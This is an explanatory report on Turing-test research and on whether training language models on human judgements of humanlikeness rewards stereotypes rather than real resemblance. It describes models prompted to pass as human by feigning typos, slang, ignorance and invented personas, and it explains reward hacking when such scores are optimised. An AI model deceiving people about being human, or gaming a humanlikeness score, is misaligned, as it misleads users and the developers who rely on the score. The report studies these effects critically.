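# Training AI to be judged human: does it reward resemblance to people or to stereotypes of people?

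## What a judgement of humanlikeness is, and how it becomes a training signal

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and has to tell the person from the machine. Machines lost for decades, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed that. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges talked to a person and to the model GPT-4.5 side by side, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The result looks paradoxical because the judges picked the model as the human more often than they picked the actual person.

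This is less paradoxical than it seems, because the judge cannot see who is writing and can only compare the messages with a prior idea of how people and machines write. A witness (either of the hidden parties) whose messages fit the judge's idea of human writing better than a real person's do will beat that person. This matters outside the game because a verdict can be recorded as a number, and developers train language models on similar numbers.

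### The imitation game and its variants

*Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator choose correctly. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though saying she was the woman would not help, because the man could say the same. He then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The real person in a modern test is in the woman's position, answering honestly but with no special way to prove that they are the human.

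Most modern versions drop the man and the woman. In the three-party form, a judge talks to one person and one machine at the same time and picks the human. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described something like the two-party form in 1952. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, each juror was to question one hidden player, and Turing saw that jurors afraid of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

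The choice of form changes what a score means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used the two-party form, which is easier to run and does not depend on how humanlike the rival witness is. Their judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. A separate group of judges, randomly assigned from the same pool of recruits, took real people for human in 67%, so GPT-4 still trailed the people. A two-party score is hard to interpret without knowing how real people scored with comparable judges.

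In the three-party form, the judge sees both an AI and a person and must pick one of them as the human. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the AI, so 50% is parity. A win rate reliably above 50% is overshoot, meaning that judges find the machine more human than the people it played against. Jones and Bergen consider this form the harder one for a machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one witness is human.

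The difficulty of a test also depends on what the judge may do. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) first gave people finished conversations to read, and the readers did little better than chance. In a live three-party version, judges chose the questions and tried to expose the machine, and they identified GPT-3.5 every time. The two set-ups differed in topics as well as format, so the comparison does not show how much choosing the questions helped, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Still, a humanlikeness score comes from a particular test with particular judges, and it may not carry over to another.

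A machine can also be the judge. The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed this in the 1990s in an article, *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, and set out the rules at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998). Under these rules, a system passes the inverted test if it cannot tell two humans apart, or a human from a machine of its own class, but can tell a human from any machine that a human judge would catch. The aim is to match people's ability to discriminate, including its limits, so a judge that caught every machine would fail. Watt argued that people recognise minds through a natural faculty, "common-sense psychology", which has its own biases, and that the ordinary Turing test relies on this faculty without examining it.

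Researchers now call this arrangement an inverted or reverse Turing test. An everyday example is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to check whether a visitor is a person.

Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, uses "reverse Turing test" in a different sense from Watt's. Three published interviews with language models had led to very different conclusions about whether the models understood anything, and Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, suggested that each model was reflecting its interviewer's intelligence. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3 being asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes, but when the questioner first told it to answer "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so. From here on, this report uses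 "reverse Turing test" only in Watt's sense, a test with a machine judge. Sejnowski's point also applies to human judges, though. In a live test, the judge's manner may shape the witness's replies, so the judge could be partly assessing a reflection of that manner.

### Judged humanlikeness and measured human similarity

In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones print two short chats with the judges' verdicts. One judge was completely certain that a student was an AI, finding the replies "too robotic" and wondering who would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. Another judge was just as certain that GPT-4o was human, because it used texting language such as "hbu" (how about you) and "prob". The model had been instructed to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes.

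Both verdicts concern judged humanlikeness, which is how human a judge takes a text or a speaker to be. Measured human similarity, by contrast, is how closely a model's outputs statistically match those of a stated sample of people. To measure it here, one would collect many chats by students and many by the model, then compare how often each group abbreviates, how long their messages are, how many mistakes they make and what they talk about. The student's chat belongs in the human sample regardless of the judge's verdict.

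A model can be judged human more often by resembling people less, even when the judge reasons well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of students write "hbu" in a chat and that ordinary chatbots almost never do. A judge who treats "hbu" as a sign of a human is using good evidence. Now suppose a model writes it in every chat, and the judge must choose between the model and a student who otherwise seem equally plausible. The model wins against the 80% of students who do not write "hbu". Against the other 20%, the judge has to guess, so the model wins half the time. Its overall win rate is 90%. A model that wrote "hbu" in 20% of its chats, as often as students do, would win 50%.

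Here, a "stereotype of humans" means a picture of people that overweights the traits thought to set them apart from machines, such as slang and typing errors. Jones and Bergen give a similar explanation of their own result. They read the test as measuring how well a witness fits the judge's internal model of humans, or how badly it fits the judge's model of AI. Some of their judges made the second comparison when they picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human, reasoning that an AI would not be so rude.

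They also argue that surface tricks alone cannot explain a win, because a winning machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. The arithmetic above supports only part of that argument. The rest of the conversation has to be convincing, or the judge will have other grounds for a verdict. But if it is convincing, one well-chosen trick can account for the entire margin by which the machine wins.

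Zhang and colleagues found evidence that the two quantities diverge in practice. They collected image captions, word associations and conversations from people and from AI models of several years ago. Human judges (1,126 across all the experiments) averaged between 53% and 57% correct on these language tasks, where chance is 50%. Simple classifiers, trained on labelled examples to tell human answers from machine ones, did far better. If the two sets of answers had had the same statistics, no classifier could have beaten chance on fresh examples, so the machine answers differed from the human ones in ways that most judges did not notice or did not use. However, the classifiers' success does not show whether these differences matter to anyone, and measured similarity always depends on which people are sampled and which features are counted.

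### How a language model learns from text and from scores

The longest stage of training is pretraining. A program goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next in the text more probable. This is imitation in a fairly strict sense. If "hbu" follows a certain phrase 2% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 2%.

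Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning. This is the same procedure on a much smaller set of conversations, chosen to show the behaviour they want, so the model is still copying examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scorer gives it a number, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This requires no example text, and the score need not depend on how often people write such an answer. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its starting point, which keeps it somewhere near the text it learned to imitate.

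The scores often come from preference pairs. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Since people cannot read everything a model writes during training, developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these choices and then does the scoring in the person's place. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

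P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a 2.2-point lead raises it to 90%. Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people, or a model imitating their choices, rate higher. Direct preference optimisation, a newer variant, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

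A verdict in a three-party Turing test has the form of a preference pair, because the judge sees two witnesses and chooses one. The judge is asked which witness is human, rather than which is better. By the formula, GPT-4.5's win rate means it scores about one point higher than the average person. A two-party verdict is simpler because it is a yes or no, which can be used directly as a score.

### Where the verdict enters

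The lightest use of a humanlikeness judgement is to choose a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In an exploratory study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models and kept the prompt that performed best. It was a persona prompt, which gives the model a character and a manner of speaking, here those of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For their 2024 experiment, they started from the best-performing prompt of an earlier study, with which a model had passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games, and revised it repeatedly after reading transcripts and judges' verdicts. In both cases human verdicts selected the character without changing the model's weights.

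A developer can also use the judge to choose among outputs. The model writes, say, sixteen replies to a message, the judge ranks them by how human they seem, and the user sees only the top one. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked replies, its weights come to reflect the judge's preferences.

The most direct method uses the judgement itself as the reward, but reinforcement learning can easily need many times more scored answers than the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen's two five-minute studies collected from 284 participants. In practice, the judge will therefore usually be a machine: a reward model fitted to human verdicts, a classifier, or another language model instructed to say which text a person wrote. Training then repeats a reverse Turing test many times, and Watt's old criterion, that the machine should err where people err, becomes a practical requirement.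 The machine's score can substitute for human judgement only to the extent that it meets this criterion. Watt also worried that a system asked to judge its own double would have a special kind of access that spoils the test, and a developer who uses one model as both writer and judge creates a similar situation.

Jones and Bergen remark that fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour as their persona prompt, and that this would not lead to substantively different conclusions. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, but the difference may matter a good deal to the model's later users. Anyone can delete a prompt, whereas a manner of speaking trained into the weights may turn up in conversations where nobody asked for it. The slang could also come with a persona whose traits or life history the model does not have. If the score rises but the model's resemblance to people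 does not, the result is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Developers still have reasons to want the score. The clearest case is companion products, chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners, because customers may stay longer with something that feels like a person. That impression is a large part of what the company sells, so judged humanlikeness is at least close to what the developer is aiming for.

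A judgement of humanlikeness is further from the target for simulated users, models that play customers so that a company can test a service before real customers use it. A simulated customer who makes three times as many typing errors as real ones will convince an onlooker but mislead the company about how its service copes. The same problem affects simulated research participants, models that answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of people. A researcher who wants to know how many students would agree with a statement needs a model whose answers match the spread of the students' answers, including dull and untypical ones, and a judge looking at one answer at a time cannot see that spread.

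## When judges pick the model over the person

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is the best-documented case of overshoot. Jones and Bergen measured it in five-minute games with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (average age about 21) and 158 paid research participants from the website Prolific (average age about 39). Each person played eight games, half as the judge and half as the human witness, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not decide afterwards what would count as a pass.

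The judge held two conversations on a split screen, wrote first in both, and could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed each of the machine's replies based on its length, because an instant answer would have revealed which witness was the machine. A typical conversation had eight messages, so judges usually decided from about four replies by each witness.

There were six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, each appeared in two versions. In the plain version, a short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The prompt also included information the human players would have, such as the rules, recent news and (for the games with students) the current psychology courses. The other version added the persona of the introverted young slang user. The two weaker comparisons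 were ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with only the plain prompt.

The table gives the win rates.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
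| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at picking out the person it is playing against. Judges who guessed without paying attention would choose each machine half the time, and every machine would pass. ELIZA was included to check for this. Judges picked out the person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were trying and could tell a person from a machine when the machine was bad enough. Both models with the persona passed in both groups.

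Overshoot, where judges pick the model more often than the person, is a stronger claim than parity. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored reliably above 50% with both the students and the Prolific workers. LLaMa did so only with the Prolific workers, and with the students it lost slightly more games than it won.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate also implies that something in the conversations separated it from the people fairly reliably, and that the judges misread the difference. If judges had been unable to tell the witnesses apart, they would have been right about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the person in 73% of games. The transcripts are public, and 557 pairs of them now form *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as judges.

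### What the persona contributed

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36%. The model had the same knowledge and was still instructed to pass as human, but it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen said in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news article about the study, that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing knowledge. Bergen also thought the models were better at appearing human than at working out what appearing human would take.

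Older results also suggest that a model's prompt affects how often judges take it for a human. In the public online two-party test that Jones and Bergen ran for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges took GPT-3.5 for a human in 20% of games. In their 2024 experiment, with a prompt adapted from the best one in the public test, GPT-3.5 reached 50%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, got 54% with the same prompt, which was not significantly higher, although Jones and Bergen had predicted it would be. The two experiments had different players, so the prompt may not explain the whole rise. But the prompt also made a large difference when people only read transcripts. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed as human 84% of the time with an informal, error-prone persona, 64% with a sardonic one and 30% with a minimal prompt.

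Jones and Bergen picked the persona prompt and models for their three-party games from a pilot. The main experiment used fresh games, so a lucky streak in the pilot cannot explain the 73%. But because of this selection, the 73% compares a character chosen for judged humanlikeness with whichever students or Prolific workers had signed up. Five prompts and seven models make only 35 possible combinations, and picking the best of 35 is very mild optimisation next to adjusting a model's weights on thousands of verdicts. With a model as capable as GPT-4.5, it was enough to beat people by a wide margin.

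### Longer games

A persona that holds up for four replies in a five-minute game might not hold up for ten, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific workers and 396 fifteen-minute games that nobody could end early. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Both language models passed again, in that judges could not reliably identify the person. The evidence that judges chose the models more often than the people is much weaker here. GPT-5's result is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05) after Jones and Bergen correct for testing several hypotheses, and LLaMa's is consistent with a 50% win rate.

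GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, which had won 76% of its games with Prolific workers, but the reason is unclear. The extra time may have helped the judges, or GPT-5 may play this character less well. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison of the two time limits, because the model, the persona and the source of players stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games. With about 150 games in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in nine.

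In the short games, judges facing LLaMa were more accurate when the game ran longer, but in the fifteen-minute games the number of messages did not affect accuracy. Longer contact may reduce a persona's advantage, but judges still did not identify the person most of the time.

### What the judges asked and what they went by

Turing expected a judge to ask about things like chess and arithmetic. In the five-minute games, only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. (One game could fall under several of these headings.)

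Judges rarely used most of the tactics that went with correct verdicts. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that judges chose their own tactics, so the better judges may just happen to like strange ones.

Questions about the weather and about human experiences were the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because they have learned from so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In their 2024 two-party test, though, questions about human experiences were among the more effective, with 75% of verdicts correct. Both the models and the format changed between the two tests, so the comparison is only rough.

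When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error or more "human" wording, followed by how the conversation went (23%), such as one witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many said only that they "can just tell". The most accurate verdicts came with more specific reasons. Some judges noticed how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question. Others chose a witness as the human because it did not know something any AI should know.

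That last reason was good evidence in these games, but it is easy to fake. The persona prompt in the 2024 experiment told the model that it was bad at maths, not very knowledgeable and unafraid to admit it. A model that follows such an instruction seems more human because it withholds correct answers it could have given.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. The students were more accurate with every tactic except one, so the choice of questions cannot be the main explanation. Jones and Bergen think common ground may have helped, since a student can check whether a witness knows the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

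In the three-party study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy among the students or the Prolific workers, and age made no difference. In Jones and Bergen's earlier public test, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting the machine, as were people who had played more games. Experience of the game also affected accuracy in the three-party study, but only among the Prolific workers. Players in that study got no feedback after each game, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

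Judges picked ELIZA over the person 23% of the time, the clearest example of how sensible reasoning can lead a judge to the wrong answer. Some judges may have been inattentive, but Jones and Bergen read the explanations and found that many had picked ELIZA for its sarcasm or rudeness. These judges knew what modern chatbots are like and concluded that ELIZA wasn't one. GPT-4o with the plain prompt is far better at conversation but did no better than ELIZA, probably because it sounded like the AI its judges already knew.

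### How a machine can beat people at seeming human

Jones and Bergen hold that a verdict measures how well a witness fits the judge's ideas of people and of AI. If so, a machine can win by seeming like the judge's idea of a person, by not seeming like the judge's idea of an AI, or both. The results may also change quickly, because people's expectations of machines keep changing.

The games do not show how much a model gains from matching judges' idea of a person and how much from defying their idea of an AI. ELIZA's wins look like the second, since nobody praised ELIZA for being a warm or interesting person. The persona could work either way, because judges expect slang from a young person on the internet but not from an assistant such as ChatGPT. One could separate the two effects by testing a character that is unlike a chatbot and also unlike most people's idea of a typical human, such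 as a pedantic retired judge who dislikes abbreviations.

Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that a machine with a 73% win rate has failed because it is distinguishable from people. They argue that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, judges might well choose one more often because of that person's personality or writing style. A machine only has to seem more human than most of the people it competes against, just as it might write better poetry or code than most people.

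This removes the paradox by explaining how any witness, human or not, can score above 50%. The comparison with poetry is less convincing. Someone who writes better poems than most people is a better poet, but a student whom judges pick more often than a classmate is not a better example of a human being. An exact copy of the players in these games would score 50%, so GPT-4.5's other 23 points must come from something it did that the players, on the whole, did not.

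Jones and Bergen also suggest that the contest was uneven. The human witnesses were trying to pass as human too, but nobody gave them a character to play. Perhaps they would have done as well as the model if they had also been told to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

This would be easy to test by giving the persona's instructions to half of the human witnesses. If the coached witnesses beat uncoached ones about as often as GPT-4.5 did, the advantage comes from the persona, and people can gain it too. If they fell short, the model must have some further advantage, perhaps because people slip or get bored when they keep up an act for five minutes. Jones and Bergen also propose offering players incentives in future tests to sharpen the judging, which might make the human witnesses try harder as well.

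### Earlier two-party results

Judges have only recently started picking models over people. Jones and Bergen note that in three-party tests with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In two-party tests, GPT-4 trailed people by 16 percentage points with its best prompt in the public online test, and by 13 in the 2024 experiment. In the version published in 2025, Jones and Bergen added a test on undergraduates in which GPT-4o, with the same prompt, was judged human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

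In each of these tests, judges mistook roughly three in ten real people for machines. Jones and Bergen's 2024 explanation is that people are easy to recognise when machines are poor, and that judges mistake more people for machines as they come to expect more of AI. If that is right, models succeed partly because judges have lost confidence in the signs they once used to recognise other people.

The 402 judges in the 2024 experiment played one game each, and their explanations show that informality could count for or against a witness. An informal tone and errors in spelling and grammar were among the top reasons for a human verdict. Being too informal or seeming to force a persona were among the top reasons for an AI verdict, whether the witness was GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a real person. Some of the people whom judges rejected for "forcing a persona" were just writing as themselves. The prompt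 told the model to make spelling mistakes and use some slang, but not to overdo either or play into a stereotype. Human judges can evidently find a performed persona excessive, at least when the excess is obvious.

### The test in Finland

Most of this evidence comes from English-speaking players in the United States. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. They recruited players through a Finnish university in May 2026 and had ChatGPT 5.2 play against them.

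The game was slower than the Californian one. A judge wrote a question, saw a person's answer and the model's side by side, chose the one they thought was human, and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%) and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain. They had predicted that the model would fail, but it passed.

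Excluding undecided cases, judges picked the model as the human 48% of the time, about as often as they picked the actual person. But with only 33 verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. The study also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to test whether the judges could detect one. And the software told the model how long the human's answer was and asked for a similar length, which removed a clue that judges might have used. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they cannot tell how much this helped the model.

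Over all 178 questions, judges were right 37% of the time, wrong 39% and undecided 24%, but the results varied with how they judged. When they relied on language, wrong verdicts outnumbered correct ones by 35 percentage points. When they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, correct verdicts led by 14 points. Correct verdicts led by 29 points when judges probed for known weaknesses of language models, though that figure comes from only 24 questions. The categories are somewhat uncertain, since the two researchers at first disagreed about 39% of the cases.

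Colloquial Finnish misled the judges more than any other cue. Sixteen players cited it in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a human. Two of those judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one example, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said, in relaxed spoken Finnish, not to worry so much about what others think. The judge chose the second as the human because of its missing comma and casual verb forms, and did not mention what either answer said.

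In most of those 23 cases, the model wrote the Finnish that struck judges as colloquial. It was not necessarily more colloquial than the people across the whole test, because judges mentioned the cue only when they noticed it and thought it decisive. Segersven and Henttonen point out that in earlier imitation games, in which people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, language was the most reliable giveaway. Human impostors tend to get local ways of speaking wrong. The Finnish judges applied a rule that works on human impostors to a model that does not have this difficulty.

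Segersven and Henttonen got the persona for this test from the model, by describing the experiment and asking for a prompt that would make a language model credible as a human. The resulting prompt described an ordinary Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, hesitates a little and is occasionally inconsistent. It also listed habits to avoid, including balanced arguments, bulleted lists and constant friendly approval. The prompt therefore covers both what people do and what chatbots do, much like Jones and Bergen's explanation. It also suggests that Bergen's remark about models not knowing what it takes to appear human no longer holds for newer ones, at least when they are asked directly.

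### Where the effect is weaker

Some other tests have been less favourable to the machines. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which everyone was both witness and judge. People "sometimes" took a model for a human, a much weaker result than preferring models to people. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who share an activity know more about its members than the words they use, and a generic persona does not cover the rest.

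Judges have the most detailed picture of a witness when the witness is supposed to be someone they know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. The author's friends and colleagues judged which of two chat partners was the real author. When the system competed with a friend pretending to be the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be chance.

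## Which cues human judges reward, and which people they misjudge

A judge may pick the wrong witness because the person and the machine wrote too much alike to tell apart, or because the judge misread a real difference between their messages. In training, a high score could therefore mean that the model writes much as people do, or that it has learned to fit judges' mistakes. GPT-4.5's wins suggest that judges misread differences, but the games don't show how much each feature of the messages misled them.

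In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They distinguish encoding (how much information about the writer the text contains), readout (which parts of that information a judge uses) and meta-readout (which parts the judge claims to use).

### How well judges tell the answers apart

The texts came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene, such as one involving a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, and explain in their own words what a character meant or did. Zhao and colleagues took answers to eight stories from people and from GPT-4 and later GPT-5. They kept only fully correct answers, so that judges could not identify a model because it had misunderstood the story. They did not tell the models to sound human. They paired each model answer with a person's answer to the same story, which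 gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

Each of the 3,824 human judges made one decision. They read the story and both answers, then tried to pick out either the AI's answer or the person's, depending on their group. They also rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task many times, each with the pairs that contained its own answers.

Zhao and colleagues measure success with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well a judge tells two things apart regardless of any habit of favouring, say, the first answer. Suppose the judge has to find the AI's answer. The hit rate is how often the judge says "first" when the AI's answer does come first, and the false-alarm rate is how often the judge says "first" when it comes second. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, and d′ is the distance between them:

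d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0 and the judge can't tell the answers apart. Rates of 75% and 25% give a d′ of about 1.35. A negative d′ means the judge can tell the answers apart but labels them the wrong way round.

| Judge | Pairs contained answers by | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
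| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People beat chance in every condition, so there is no overshoot here. These models were answering a question without playing a character. But people found GPT-5 much harder to identify than GPT-4. A judge who doesn't favour either position is right about 75% of the time at a d′ of 1.36, and about 55% of the time at a d′ of 0.27.

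People also did worse when they looked for the person than when they looked for the AI, even though finding one identifies the other. This suggests that they had a more useful idea of how AI writes than of how people write. Humanlikeness scores usually come from the harder task, picking out the person.

### What the answers contained and what judges used

To find out how much the answers differed, Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of each one, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition, detail and conversational tone. They chose features that judges had mentioned in their explanations, so people can notice them. They then trained a simple classifier to pick out the person's answer from the differences within each pair. It was right 98.3% of the time with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5.

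GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's, but still easy to tell apart from them. This greater similarity explains only part of the judges' decline. On the d′ scale, the classifier's performance fell from roughly 4.2 to 2.9, or by about a third. The judges' d′ fell by over 40% when they looked for the AI and by about three quarters when they looked for the person. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, since the classifier learned from labelled pairs and each judge saw only one pair, without feedback. Even so, the texts contained enough information to avoid most of the judges' errors with GPT-5.

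GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's, with fewer typing errors. Judges treated long answers as a sign of AI, which worked well. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer than people's, and the best clues were their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. Judges made little use of either clue and kept giving weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying a rule they had learned from older models.

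The researchers measured this by comparing the weight judges gave each feature with the weight they should have given it. A score of 1 means that judges weighted the features in the right proportions and directions, 0 means that the two sets of weights were unrelated, and −1 means that the proportions were right but every direction was reversed. With GPT-4's answers, judges scored 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the person. With GPT-5's, they scored 0.62 and 0.35.

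As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the person's. This choice was usually right when it was looking for the AI and usually wrong when it was looking for the person, which accounts for its negative d′ in the table. It also strongly tended to choose whichever answer came first. Using its "which is human?" verdicts as a reward would have favoured long answers, although the people in this experiment wrote short ones.

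GPT-5 was far better, scoring above 0.9 for its use of the features on both tasks. Zhao and colleagues speculate that a model that writes more like people also becomes a more expert reader. But GPT-5 judged only its own answers against people's, so the experiment can't separate general skill from familiarity with its own style.

### Whether judges know what they go by

Much of the evidence from live tests consists of judges' explanations, which are only useful if people know why they chose as they did. Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing the reasons people gave with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-4o coded each explanation for the features it mentioned and whether each was taken as a sign of a human or an AI. Two researchers coded a tenth of the explanations themselves and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

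People's explanations were a fair guide to the features they used when judging GPT-4's answers, scoring 0.64 and 0.62 on a scale like the one above. The explanations were less reliable with GPT-5's answers. When people looked for the AI, the features they mentioned predicted the features they used no better than chance.

GPT-5's explanations scored only about 0.30 on both tasks. They usually mentioned features that affected its choices but often got the direction of the effect wrong. For example, they listed detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, when all three made GPT-5 more likely to judge a text human. A developer who used such a model as a judge could not rely on its explanations to find out what it was rewarding.

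### Profiles chosen to fit what people trust

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had already shown what happens when someone uses judges' mistakes to choose texts. They studied short self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the site Guru. They fine-tuned two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on tens of thousands of real self-descriptions and had them write new ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged which self-descriptions were real.

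In the three main experiments, judges were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. They did no better when offered a bonus for accuracy or when told after each profile whether they had been right. But they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some ideas about what to look for.

Jakesch and colleagues worked out those ideas by testing which features of a profile predicted that readers would judge it to be AI-written, and whether the same features predicted that it actually was. Separate groups of readers labelled the profiles for nonsense, repetition and grammatical problems, and software measured the other features.

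| Feature of the profile | Judges took it as a sign of | What it indicated in these profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A person |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | AI |
| "I" and "me", mentions of family | A person | Neither |
| A focus on the past | A person | Neither |

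Jakesch and colleagues' judges would have been right 58.8% of the time if they had gone only by nonsense and repetition, but their other ideas cancelled out this advantage. Even 58.8% is far below what Zhao and colleagues' classifier achieved, perhaps because the models that wrote these profiles had trained on the kind of text they were imitating. The human and AI profiles were therefore fairly similar, and the judges misread some of the differences that remained.

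The three follow-up experiments are the most relevant to training. Jakesch and colleagues used the verdicts from the first experiments to build classifiers that predicted whether people would take a profile for human. The classifiers were right only about 58% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The researchers generated many new profiles, kept the fifth that the classifiers rated most human, and showed a random sample of these to new judges alongside real profiles and unselected AI ones.

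Judges took the real profiles for human 51.7% of the time, the unselected AI profiles 51.6% of the time, and the selected AI profiles 65.7% of the time, rising to 71% among the freelancers' profiles. Imitation had made the AI profiles about as likely as real ones to be judged human, and selection by judges' impressions made them more likely. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, and the selection was mild, keeping one profile in five using a poor predictor.

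One of the selected freelancer profiles introduces its supposed author as a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa, who enjoys making people laugh and is "a master at none". A real profile from the same site lists 19 years in journalism and interviews with executives. The grandmother's profile sounds warm and personal, but a company looking for a freelancer would learn less from it. Jakesch and colleagues did not report whether the selected profiles as a group resembled real ones less than ordinary AI profiles did. They probably did, because ordinary AI profiles mentioned family about as often as real ones, and the selection favoured profiles that mentioned it.

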